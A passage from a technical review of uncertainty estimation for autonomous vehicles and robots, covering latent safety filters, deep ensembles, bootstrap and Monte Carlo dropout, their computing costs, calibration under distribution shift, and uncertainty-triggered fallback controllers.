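Models that predict future images or codes have a similar weakness. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one without examples of a car entering a forbidden area. When they used it to predict a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. They conclude that checking the predicted code alone leads to overconfidence, because the model turns unfamiliar situations into familiar codes. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that such optimistic predictions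 can delay a safety intervention when the robot needs it.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether an encoder keeps information about an obstacle. The test used 600 pairs of scenes in a simulated maze. In each pair, a ball had the same position, speed and planned push, but a block was in a different location, so the push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. An encoder trained to predict the next code gave both scenes nearly identical codes, although the block was visible in the images. A safety filter that used those codes made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs.

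This encoder was not a VAE, and the test covers only one maze. But every training episode included a block, so the encoder lost information about even a familiar obstacle.

### Preserving the obstacle

Mootz and colleagues also trained a separate encoder only on labels that marked each action as safe or unsafe. The filter based on it made the right decision for both scenes in 86% of the pairs. When they instead added the labels to the original encoder's training, the filter did so in only 10%. The labels came from collisions with walls and the block, so the test does not show whether the separate encoder would preserve information about a new kind of obstacle.

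Kulkarni, Nguyen and Alexis (2023), in *Semantically-enhanced Deep Collision Prediction for Autonomous Navigation using Aerial Robots*, changed a VAE's reconstruction loss for a similar reason. Their drone compresses a depth image of 270 by 480 pixels to 128 numbers and uses these to predict collisions for a library of motion primitives. Because an ordinary loss gives little weight to small objects, they gave each pixel of a labelled thin obstacle at least 15 times the normal weight, and more for smaller obstacles. A 100-pixel rod gets a weight of 60 per pixel. This helps the VAE preserve rods and wires, but someone has to know in advance that these objects matter.

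*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020) uses erasure to detect obstacles. One network repaints patches of the road to match their surroundings, which tends to remove any obstacle. A second network compares the repainted image with the original, which still contains the obstacle. McAllister and colleagues' predictor receives only the rebuilt image, so it misses any obstacle that has been erased.

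The second network also has to ignore harmless differences, since repainting never reproduces lane markings and road texture exactly. Lis and colleagues trained it on street images with people, vehicles and signs pasted onto the road to teach it which differences indicate an object. It detected kinds of obstacles that were not in its training data and outperformed earlier single-camera methods on two datasets. Several methods based on uncertainty did much worse on unfamiliar road surfaces because they treated the new texture as an anomaly.

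This approach searches only the area that another network has marked as drivable, and only for objects that differ from the road around them, so it would not flag an unfamiliar junction with nothing lying on it.

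## Uncertainty from ensembles, bootstrap and Monte Carlo dropout

A driving system can also measure the uncertainty of its own policy or collision predictor instead of using a separate detector. The bootstrap predictor that prevented the most crashes in McAllister and colleagues' model-car test works this way. A black ceiling doesn't necessarily raise this uncertainty, because the measure depends on the predictions rather than on how the image looks.

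A single network's output is not enough to tell whether the training data contain similar cases. If the network predicts a 50% probability of collision, the data may contain many similar manoeuvres, half of which ended in a crash, or they may contain none and the network produced 50% by accident. Several networks trained for the same task can separate these cases, because they should all give about 50% when there is plenty of similar data, but one may give 10% and another 90% when there is none.

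For *N* predictions *p₁* to *p_N*, the mean and variance are

*μ* = (1/*N*) · Σ *pᵢ*

*σ*² = (1/*N*) · Σ (*pᵢ* − *μ*)²

The spread *σ* serves as the estimate of model uncertainty. Ensembles, bootstrap and Monte Carlo dropout differ in how they produce the *N* predictions.

### Networks with different starting weights

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks of the same design as a default. The procedure is short:

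1. The training program gives each network different random starting weights.
2. Each network trains on the whole data set, in its own random order.
3. In use, every network receives the same image, and the program computes the mean and spread of their outputs.

Training pushes all the networks towards the same answers on the training data, so they agree there. On other inputs, their outputs depend partly on the starting weights and can differ, although training doesn't force them to.

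For a quantity such as a steering angle, each network outputs a mean *μᵢ* and a variance *vᵢ*. The variance covers noise in the data, such as drivers who take different branches of the same fork. Training minimises the two-term formula behind the VAE reconstruction probability, with the recorded value in place of the pixel, so predicting a large variance has a cost. The variance of the whole ensemble is

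*σ*² = (1/*N*) · Σ *vᵢ* + (1/*N*) · Σ (*μᵢ* − *μ*)²

The first part is the average noise, and the second is the disagreement between the networks, which represents the model uncertainty. On a toy problem with 20 training points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks with ordinary squared error and found that their disagreement alone gave a poorer uncertainty estimate than networks that also learned the variance.

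### Bootstrap resampling

The bootstrap adds a second source of difference between the networks by training each one on its own resample of the data. To make a resample, the program draws *n* examples at random, with replacement, from the data set of *n* examples, so some appear several times and others not at all.

The chance that a resample omits a given example is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or about 37% for large *n*. If the recordings contain only one example of a flooded street, more than a third of the networks will never train on it, but with ten examples almost every network will train on at least a few. Resampling therefore makes the networks differ most where the data are sparse, which is where a monitor relies on their disagreement.

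Bootstrap resampling limits each network to about 63% of the distinct training examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their ensembles worse. They argue that resampling suits models that always reach the same solution from the same data, whereas neural networks already reach different solutions because they start from random weights. McAllister and colleagues did not include an ensemble trained on the full data in their comparison, so it does not show whether resampling also makes ensembles worse for driving.

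### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. At every training step, the program switches off a random share of the units by setting their outputs to zero. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on:

1. The trained network processes an image with a random set of units switched off.
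2. The program repeats this *T* times, with a new random set each time.
3. It takes the mean of the *T* outputs as the prediction.
4. It computes their variance and adds a constant 1/*τ*, which stands for the assumed noise in the data.

The constant is the same for every image, so only the variance between passes can make one image look less familiar than another.

Gal and Ghahramani justify the procedure with Bayesian statistics, which treats the network's weights *ω* as unknown and gives each possible set of weights a probability. The distribution after training on data *D* is the posterior, *p(ω | D)*. The ideal prediction averages over it:

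*p(y | x, D)* = ∫ *p(y | x, ω)* · *p(ω | D)* d*ω*

Computing this posterior exactly is infeasible for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani replace it with a simpler distribution *q(ω)*, which randomly sets some columns of the network's weight matrices to zero. This has the same effect as switching off units, so each dropout pass uses weights drawn from *q*. They prove that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, brings *q* as close as possible to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions. An engineer can therefore get an uncertainty estimate from an existing dropout network without retraining it.

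Even the best approximation that Monte Carlo dropout can reach may be far from the true posterior. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls the approximation coarse and notes that it often understates model uncertainty. The estimate also depends on the dropout rate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that engineers often set this rate by hand, whereas a real posterior must depend on the data. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. A variant called concrete dropout partly answers the objection by learning the rate during training.

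### Memory and running time

*neuralGAM* (2025), which describes a statistics package, gives a simple formula for comparing computing time. If training one network takes time *T* and one pass takes time *P*, training a network and running 150 dropout passes takes *T* + 150*P*. An ensemble of ten takes 10*T* + 10*P* and needs ten times the storage. The paper concludes that dropout is usually faster overall, because training takes much longer than a pass. This may not hold in a car, where training is finished before the drive but the passes are repeated for every image.

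In *Visual Analysis of Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Deep Image Synthesis* (2024), an ensemble of 20 networks took 239 hours to train and 1,440 MB to store, compared with 17.6 hours and 72 MB for a dropout network. But the ensemble was faster at inference, taking 0.031 seconds per image compared with 0.077 seconds for 100 dropout passes.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, timed the methods on a small steering network, using a desktop processor without a graphics card:

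| Method | Passes per image | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of 5 | 5 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 50 | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout | 32 | 13.6 ms |
| Dropout | 128 | 46.9 ms |
| Variational autoencoder | 1 | 12.8 ms |

Each pass takes between 0.35 and 0.5 milliseconds with either method, so the small ensemble is faster only because it makes fewer passes. It is also faster than the autoencoder, which is supposed to need less computation. Memory was not a problem, because each network needs only about 4.7 MB. The program used 1.37 GB with 50 networks and 635 MB with dropout.

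Toubeh and Tokekar (2019), in *Risk-Aware Planning by Confidence Estimation from Deep Learning-Based Perception*, found the opposite with a much larger network that labels every pixel of an aerial image. Their bootstrap ensemble was orders of magnitude slower than dropout because the computer had to read each network from memory separately, whereas Grewal and colleagues kept all their networks loaded. An ensemble is therefore fast only if the onboard computer has enough memory to keep all the networks loaded.

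Dropout has a similar limit. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run in parallel and take no longer than one pass. In Toubeh and Tokekar's test, this held for up to five passes, which filled the graphics card, and the time rose steeply after that. *Fully Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports about 120 milliseconds for an ensemble with dropout when the passes ran one after another. A car at 6 m/s travels about 0.7 metres in that time.

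Small vehicles can make only a few predictions per input. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) used 64 dropout passes in simulation but only 16 on a small physical car, which let it process about 20 images a second. For motion tracking on a mobile processor, *CUAHN-VIO* (2022) considered only ensembles of fewer than three networks, although three gave much better uncertainty estimates than one. Removing unneeded units helps a little. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) cut a three-network ensemble from 44 to 33 MB this way, and its average error in measuring the distance to the car ahead grew by only a centimetre.

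The extra computation an ensemble needs does not always give a better uncertainty estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compared an ensemble of ten networks with a concrete dropout network on predicting the results of simulated bumper crashes. The ensemble understated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two, measured by how often its stated ranges contained the true value. The dropout network achieved full coverage with about a quarter of the training hours, on a cheaper graphics card.

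### From disagreement to speed

Suppose five networks predict a car's probability of collision in a familiar corridor as 0.05, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.07. The mean is 0.06 and the spread is about 0.009. In an unfamiliar hall, the same networks predict 0.05, 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.40 and a spread of about 0.31.

A planner can use both numbers by treating the mean plus a multiple *λ* of the spread as the risk. Let the car prefer a speed of 4 m/s and choose the speed *v* with the lowest cost:

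cost(*v*) = (4 − *v*)² + 5 · (*μ* + *λσ*) · *v*²

The first term penalises any departure from 4 m/s. The second is the risk multiplied by the harm of a collision, which grows with the square of the speed. If the five predictions do not change with speed, the speed that minimises the sum of the two terms is 4 / (1 + 5(*μ* + *λσ*)).

| Place | Speed with *λ* = 0 | Speed with *λ* = 1 | Speed with *λ* = 2 |
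| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar corridor | 3.1 m/s | 3.0 m/s | 2.9 m/s |
| Unfamiliar hall | 1.3 m/s | 0.9 m/s | 0.7 m/s |

The higher mean alone slows the car in the hall. Including the spread with *λ* = 2 then halves the car's speed there but reduces it by only 6% in the corridor. If all five networks had given 0.40, the car would drive at 1.3 m/s whatever the value of *λ*.

With *λ* = 2, the risk in the hall is 0.40 + 0.62 = 1.02, which is too large to be a probability. A planner that needs a probability must add the spread earlier in the calculation.

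### A quadrotor and a car that slow down when unsure

*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) used a cost of this kind for robots that learn to avoid obstacles by hitting them. The robots need collisions as training examples, so the aim is to have those collisions at low speed. The collision predictor is a set of networks, each trained on its own bootstrap resample, with dropout left on at prediction time. It combines the two methods because a robot has time for only a few bootstrap networks, which give inaccurate uncertainty estimates, and dropout alone understates the uncertainty.

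The network's last step turns a raw output *f*, which can be any number, into a probability with the logistic function *L(f)* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*f*)). Kahn and colleagues add the spread before this step:

cost = *C*_task + *L*(*E*[*f*] + *λ*_std · √*Var*[*f*]) · *λ*_coll · ‖*v*‖²

*C*_task penalises departures from the desired speed and direction, *v* is the velocity at the end of the planned actions, and *λ*_coll sets the weight given to collisions. Like Richter and colleagues' 2015 planner, the robot starts executing the option with the lowest total penalty from a fixed list and keeps replanning, which is called model predictive control (MPC).

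Converted back to raw outputs, the five predictions for the corridor give a risk of 6% without the spread and 8% with *λ*_std = 2. Those for the hall give 36% and 95%. Adding the spread before applying *L* keeps the risk from exceeding 100%. It also accounts for disagreement that is hard to see in the probabilities. For example, raw outputs of −4 and −8 correspond to 1.8% and 0.03%, which both look like confident predictions of safety. Their mean is −6 and their spread is 2, so with *λ*_std = 2 the risk is *L*(−2), or 12%.

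In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly forward at 0.5 m/s past a cylinder, using 50 bootstrap networks and images of 16 by 16 pixels. When it ignored the spread of the networks' predictions, it approached the target speed but had fast collisions while learning. Taking the spread into account made the collisions slower. With a very large *λ*_std, the quadrotor never reached its best performance.

Kahn and colleagues also tested whether the spread did more than make the quadrotor fly cautiously. They replaced it with a constant, so that the penalty was the same everywhere. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety, and 100 made flying safer but much slower. Raising *λ*_coll did not help either. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because it indicates that the networks' predictions differed more in dangerous places than in harmless ones.

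The experiments on real robots used only five bootstrap networks because time was limited. A quadrotor with a target speed of 1.6 m/s had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, with *λ*_std = 2 than with *λ*_std = 0, but it took longer to approach the target. A pilot stepped in before each crash, and these interventions were counted as collisions. A remote-control car with a target speed of 1.2 m/s had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s with *λ*_std = 1 than with *λ*_std = 0, and drove about as fast. By the end of training, almost 70% of the car's runs were free of collisions with either setting. The 13% difference could easily be chance, since it comes from two training sessions per setting.

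All of these crashes happened while the robots were training in one place with one simple obstacle course. The networks disagreed because they had not yet been trained on much data, and the experiments did not test a trained robot in a new place.

Toubeh and Tokekar applied the same principle to routes. Their planner assigns each pixel of an aerial image a cost based on the class the network predicts there, such as 1 for road and 140 for a person, plus *λ* times the spread of that cost. On 20 images, the true cost of the chosen routes fell by 13% with dropout and by 8% with bootstrap. The dropout planner still badly underestimated the cost of its routes, predicting an average of 1,346 when the true average was 6,911.

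### Switching a rally car to model predictive control

*Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (Lee, Saigol and Theodorou, 2018) uses uncertainty to take control away from the network. The policy steers a simulated one-fifth-scale rally car at 5 m/s from a single camera image. It learned by imitating a model predictive controller (MPC) that has full information about the car's state. The network runs with dropout and also outputs an estimate of the noise. When the combined uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the MPC takes over the steering.

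A program learns the threshold by drawing candidate values at random, testing each in a run where an unfamiliar input appears, keeping the best ones and drawing new candidates near them. A run earns one point for every time step in which the network still drives after the unfamiliar input appears, plus *T* points if it succeeds, where *T* is the length of a full run in steps. Without the points for driving, the best threshold would be zero, because the MPC controller drives better than the network.

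Suppose a run lasts 200 steps and an obstacle appears at step 100. An immediate handover that avoids the obstacle scores about 200 points. A successful handover 30 steps later scores about 230, and a failed run scores at most 100. The program therefore favours the latest handover that still works in its tests, which is a strange target for a safety system. It also tests the threshold only after the unfamiliar input has appeared, so a false alarm on an ordinary stretch of track does not directly lower the score.

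When an obstacle that was absent from the training data came into view, the uncertainty rose significantly, and the MPC controller took over in time to avoid it. The method also worked on a simulated cart that balances a pole, both when the cart's mass suddenly changed and when a strange object appeared in the image. Lee and colleagues report these results as learning curves, without a crash rate. They also found that the uncertainty in the driving simulator rose far later than ideal, and a threshold trained to wait adds to the delay.

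Some of the same researchers later tested switching on a real car of this size. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, trained three dropout networks to steer, one from satellite positioning and one from each of two cameras. The car followed whichever network had the lowest variance. When each network drove alone with artificial noise on its sensor, the car crashed promptly in all ten attempts. The combined system completed 51 laps without a failure, although noise repeatedly affected each sensor in turn and then both cameras together. The noise was crude, consisting of grey bars across the image and positions outside the track, and at least one sensor was always clean.

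### Gradual caution or a hard switch

Kahn and colleagues' robots need no threshold or separate fallback. They slow down slightly when disagreement rises slightly, so a slightly wrong estimate does limited harm. A hard switch, like Richter and Roy's threshold, lacks this gradual response.

However, if a robot only slows down, the network that has become unreliable still steers it. This is acceptable for a small quadrotor because a gentle bump is harmless. A car on a public road may need a different steering command as well as a lower speed. In that case, switching to a controller that does not depend on the network is worth the abrupt change.

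Blending the two commands is unsafe because steering left and steering right around an obstacle average to driving straight ahead, the same problem as at the fork in the road. Lee and colleagues therefore chose a single network at each moment.

In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) used a network that generates 128 possible paths for each image, at 29 images a second. The car brakes if the variance of the planned speeds exceeds a threshold. In simulated towns that were not in the training data, this rule cut collisions with vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre and raised the driving score from 76.4 to 78.1. The gain is uncertain because scores varied by four or five points between evaluations. Driving slightly slower all the time raised the score by a similar amount but made the car run out of time more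 often.

In denser traffic, the braking rule still reduced collisions, from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but it caused more timeouts and the driving score fell slightly. The rule also responds to unpredictable road users, not only to unfamiliar input. Of the 100 most uncertain moments in one evaluation, 83 involved other road users, whose movements would remain hard to predict with any amount of training data.

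## How these uncertainty estimates behave under distribution shift

Ensembles, bootstrap and Monte Carlo dropout can detect unfamiliar input only if their predictions vary on it. Training does not ensure this, so the variation on a new kind of image can be large or close to zero. In tests between 2018 and 2024, ensembles usually became less certain in unfamiliar conditions. Dropout was less reliable, and all three methods can give confident wrong answers.

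### When every network makes the same mistake

Suppose five networks predict collisions for a robot car, and a grey crate stands on a grey floor. In the training images, every large plain grey area was free floor. Each network can learn from this that grey is safe, so all five predict a collision probability of 0.05 for driving straight into the crate. The mean is 0.05 and the spread is zero, so in the earlier speed example the car would choose 3.2 m/s whatever the value of *λ*, faster than it drove in the familiar corridor.

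Let *y* be 1 if the manoeuvre ends in a collision and 0 if it does not. For any set of predictions,

(1/*N*) · Σ (*pᵢ* − *y*)² = *σ*² + (*μ* − *y*)²

The left side is the networks' average squared error. The right side splits it into their disagreement, *σ*², and the squared error of their mean prediction. A monitor can compute the disagreement while the car drives, but not the error of the mean, which depends on the unknown *y*. For the crate, the disagreement is 0 and the error of the mean is 0.95², or about 0.90. In the earlier example of the unfamiliar hall, where the predictions ranged from 0.05 to 0.9, a collision would give a disagreement of 0.10 and an error of the mean of 0.36, for a total of 0.46. The monitor therefore warns only about the hall, even though the networks' average error is larger for the crate.

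Random starting weights make the networks differ, but they share an architecture and training images, so they can learn the same shortcuts. Combining networks of different designs does not reliably solve this. The four strongest driving models that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested all fell to a score of zero at the wall with the printed road.

### Resampling where there are no data

Bootstrap resampling adds variety only where there are examples to leave out or repeat. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes an agent that learns by trial and error and has never received a reward. Every resample of its experience contains only zeros, so every network may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in situations the agent has never encountered. A collision predictor has the same problem if its recordings contain 10,000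 safe manoeuvres and no crashes, because a network that always predicts "no collision" fits every resample perfectly.

Their remedy is to pair each network with a randomly chosen partner network that stays fixed during training. The prediction is the sum of the two outputs. Suppose the correct answer on a familiar input is 0, and two partners output 0.3 and −0.2. The trained networks learn to output −0.3 and 0.2, so both sums are 0. On an unfamiliar input, the partners might output −0.8 and 0.6. If the trained networks still output about −0.3 and 0.2, the sums are about −1.1 and 0.8, and the disagreement is large.

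Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure gives the exact Bayesian uncertainty for linear models with normally distributed noise. There is no such proof for deep networks. A network that has learned to cancel its partner's output on familiar images may also cancel it on an unfamiliar one.

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) makes the same criticism of the bootstrap but proposes a different remedy, a prior distribution over the data themselves. This prior covers regions without observations, so the uncertainty there does not vanish. The imaginary examples in Richter and colleagues' 2015 formula had a similar role. Both newer methods come from research on exploration rather than driving, and in exploration an agent should seek out what it is unsure about.

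### What determines the spread of dropout

Consider a network whose last layer adds up the outputs *hⱼ* of its hidden units, each multiplied by a weight *wⱼ*. If dropout switches off a share *r* of these units and scales up the rest to keep the mean unchanged, the variance of the prediction is

*r* / (1 − *r*) · Σ *wⱼ*² *hⱼ*²

Suppose 100 units contribute 0.01 each, for a prediction of 1. The spread is 0.023 at a dropout rate of 5% and 0.065 at 30%, nearly three times as large with the same weights and image.

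The formula contains no count of training examples. An unfamiliar image raises the spread if it makes the units respond strongly. It can also lower the spread if it leaves ReLU units at zero, as the grey crate might, because switching off a unit that is already at zero doesn't change the output.

Osband and colleagues also prove that dropout's spread stays the same however many times the whole training set is duplicated. Training minimises an average over the examples, and duplicating all of them changes neither that average nor the best weights. They concede that the case is somewhat contrived, since new recordings are never exact copies, but it shows that the spread does not measure how much evidence the network has. Bootstrap does respond to duplicates, because the chance that a resample omits a given example falls from about 37% to 14% when every example appears twice. Concrete dropout,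 which learns its dropout rate from the data, improves the estimate as data accumulate, but without a guarantee of how fast.

### Stated confidence on distorted images

The broadest early comparison used classifiers. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested several methods on images, text and advertising data that differed more and more from the training data. One of their measures was calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a classifier is 90% confident about 100 images and right about 70 of them, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error sorts all predictions into groups *B* by confidence and averages the gaps:

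error = Σ (|*B*| / *n*) · |accuracy(*B*) − confidence(*B*)|

Here |*B*| is the number of predictions in a group and *n* the total number.

For images, Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the distorted test sets met or exceeded.

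| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Single network, rescaled | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The rescaled network divides its class scores by a number chosen so that its confidence matches its accuracy on familiar images. This helped with mild distortions, but helped less as the distortions grew stronger. On the advertising data, rescaling made the predicted probabilities worse than those of the original network. An engineer who checks a monitor's confidence only on ordinary roads can therefore learn little about how the monitor will behave on unfamiliar ones.

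Dropout was about as good as the ensemble on typical CIFAR-10 distortions and clearly worse on the harder ones. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from its size. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. The uncertainty estimates from every method, including ensembles, got worse as the shift increased.

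Results on entirely new kinds of input were mixed. When Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, most of the methods were highly confident. Ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 did become uncertain about photographs of house numbers. In a test with DNA from 10 known and 60 unknown groups of bacteria, the ensemble was again the best method, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were right.

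A driving monitor that switches to the fallback at a threshold may not need good calibration, because it works as long as dangerous images score higher than harmless ones. A planner that multiplies a collision probability by a penalty does need the probability to be about right, because an error can change which manoeuvre it chooses.

### Missing sensor readings and uncooperative pedestrians

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, combined bootstrapping and dropout in a simulated robot that avoids a moving pedestrian. Five bootstrap networks each made 20 dropout passes, so every decision used 100 predictions and took about 32 milliseconds. The robot chose among 11 motion primitives using a weighted sum of the mean collision probability, its variance and time to the goal.

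The training pedestrians cooperated by moving out of the robot's way. Lütjens and colleagues then corrupted the robot's observations in four ways absent from the training data. They measured uncertainty as the sum of the variances for the 11 primitives.

| Observations | Average uncertainty |
| --- | --- |
| As in training | 0.36 |
| Random noise on position and velocity | 0.82 |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 |
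| One observation in five missing | 1.93 |
| Position hidden | 2.41 |

The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so the largest possible sum is 2.75. The predictions were close to an even split between "certain collision" and "no collision" when the pedestrian's position was hidden. In three of the four tests, the robot had fewer collisions than a version that ignored the variance. With missing observations, the two versions collided about equally often, but the version that ignored the variance took longer to reach its goal.

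When Lütjens and colleagues replaced the cooperative pedestrians with uncooperative ones, the uncertainty did not rise significantly. The tests therefore do not support the claim in their abstract that the robot cautiously avoids pedestrians whose behaviour it has not encountered before. They say the uncooperative pedestrians may not have been new to the networks, because cooperative ones also walk in a straight line when they are far away, or dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty.

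A further reason may be that the two kinds of test change different things. Sensor faults change the input, which Hodge and colleagues call a covariate shift. An uncooperative pedestrian can have the same position and velocity as a cooperative one until the time comes to step aside. Before that, only the relation between the observation and the outcome has changed. The networks receive nothing unusual, so neither their disagreement nor a novelty detector can reveal the danger in advance.

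### Driving models on unfamiliar roads

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble of driving models on recordings from one simulated town, then tested it on hills, roundabouts and turns at unusual angles, none of which the town contained. Each model rates a path *y* by *q(y | x)*, the probability density that an expert driver would take it given the observation *x*. The planner searches for a path with a high rating that leads to the goal. The uncertainty is the variance of log *q(y | x)* across the ensemble.

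Filos and colleagues used the disagreement to choose a path as well as to detect novelty. In one version, each path counts only as much as its lowest rating. Suppose three models rate three paths at a roundabout as follows, where higher is better:

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest rating | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut left across the island | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | 12.7 |
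| Leave the road on the right | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Follow the curve | −3 | −3 | −4 | −4 | 0.2 |

Using only model 1, the planner would cut across the island, and using only model 2, it would leave the road. Ranking paths by their lowest rating favours the curve, because no model rates it as terrible. But if all three models gave the path across the island a rating of −1, the planner would take it, and the variance between their ratings would be zero.

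In the experiments, the share of drives that reached the destination without an accident or a traffic violation was:

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, highest rating | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Ensemble, average rating | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, lowest rating | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The planner in the highest-rating row also used an ensemble, but it scored each path by the highest rating any model gave it. It did worse than a single model on turns and roundabouts, so the benefit came from using the models' disagreement cautiously, not just from having more networks. The standard errors reach 14 percentage points, so the improvement on turns could be chance. The improvement on roundabouts is more convincing, although the best planner still failed on more than half of those drives.

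To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes per method that led to a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the single model's likelihood was not, much like the image likelihoods that ranked house numbers as more familiar than the training photographs. Filos and colleagues say only that their method detects and recovers from some distribution shifts. When it cannot recover, they propose that the car ask a human driver to take over or switch to a safe policy.

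### Failures on a simulated track

Grewal and colleagues compared ensembles, dropout and an autoencoder as predictors of driving failures. They used recorded laps from a simulator in which a small steering network drove at 30 mph and left the road 265 times. Some failures happened in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, and some in milder rain, fog or snow. Others happened in sunshine because the steering network was faulty, for example from inadequate training. All the detectors learned only from sunny driving. The autoencoder was a VAE with a two-dimensional latent code, scored by mean squared error.

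A detector had to raise an alarm in the three seconds before a failure, and Grewal and colleagues scored each of those seconds separately. They combined recall *R*, the share of failures detected, and precision *P*, the share of alarms that were correct, into one score:

*F₃* = 10 · *P* · *R* / (9 · *P* + *R*)

This score gives recall much more weight than precision, on the grounds that a missed failure costs more than a false alarm. The averages over the three seconds, out of 100, were:

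| Detector | Extreme conditions | Milder weather | Faulty network in sunshine | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| Autoencoder | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |

The ensembles were significantly better than the autoencoder overall, while the difference between dropout and the autoencoder was not significant. More dropout passes did not help. Dropout detected most failures, but only 37% of its alarms were correct, compared with 78% for the ensemble of five.

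In extreme conditions, the autoencoder outperformed the ensemble of five. The ensemble detected every failure, but only 42% of its alarms were correct, while the autoencoder detected 95% of failures and 72% of its alarms were correct. If the score weighted precision and recall equally, the autoencoder would score 82 and the ensemble 59. A vehicle whose fallback is a hard stop might be better off with the autoencoder in these conditions, because fewer of its alarms are false.

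The autoencoder was weak at detecting failures caused by faulty driving networks, because images of a sunny road resemble the training images however badly the car is steering. It still detected 57% of these failures, probably because a car that drifts towards the edge of the road records unusual images.

The laps came from earlier work, and Grewal and colleagues trained new steering networks for their ensembles, so the disagreement they measured seems to come from different networks than the ones that left the road. This makes the ensembles' success on these drives harder to interpret, because the disagreement may reflect the car's unusual position more than a fault in the driving network. The test also covers only one simulator and one simple task, staying on an otherwise empty track.

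Warnings were also less reliable the earlier they came before a failure. The overall score for the ensemble of five was 96 in the last second before a failure and 80 three seconds before it, while the autoencoder's score dropped from 89 to 61. In milder weather, the ensemble of five detected 70% of failures three seconds ahead, and the autoencoder detected 62%.

### Novelty detection and ensembles as triggers for a fallback

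Grewal and colleagues scored alarms but did not switch to another controller. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did, though in video streaming. Their learned policy chooses the quality of each few seconds of video from recent network speeds. The fallback is a simple rule based on how much video the player has already downloaded. They compared three triggers:

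- A novelty detector scores recent network speeds. It is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the training data.
- An ensemble of policies contains five policies trained separately, and the trigger responds when their choices differ.
- An ensemble of value functions contains five networks that predict how well one policy will do, and the trigger responds when their predictions differ.

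Rotman and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that all three systems did equally well when the training and test data matched, then tested the systems on 30 mismatched combinations. Without a trigger, the learned policy usually did worse than the simple rule and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. All three triggers improved its average, median and worst results.

The ensemble of policies did worst, with an average result below random choice. Novelty detection had the best average and worst-case results, and the value functions had the best single result. Novelty detection was also by far the fastest to train, taking under eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value function and eight for each policy.

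They suspect that the policies disagreed too much on familiar data. Five policies that learn by trial and error can find five different good strategies, so their actions can differ even in familiar situations. The threshold then has to be high to avoid constant false alarms, and the disagreement in new situations may not exceed it. The value functions avoid this problem because they all evaluate the same policy.

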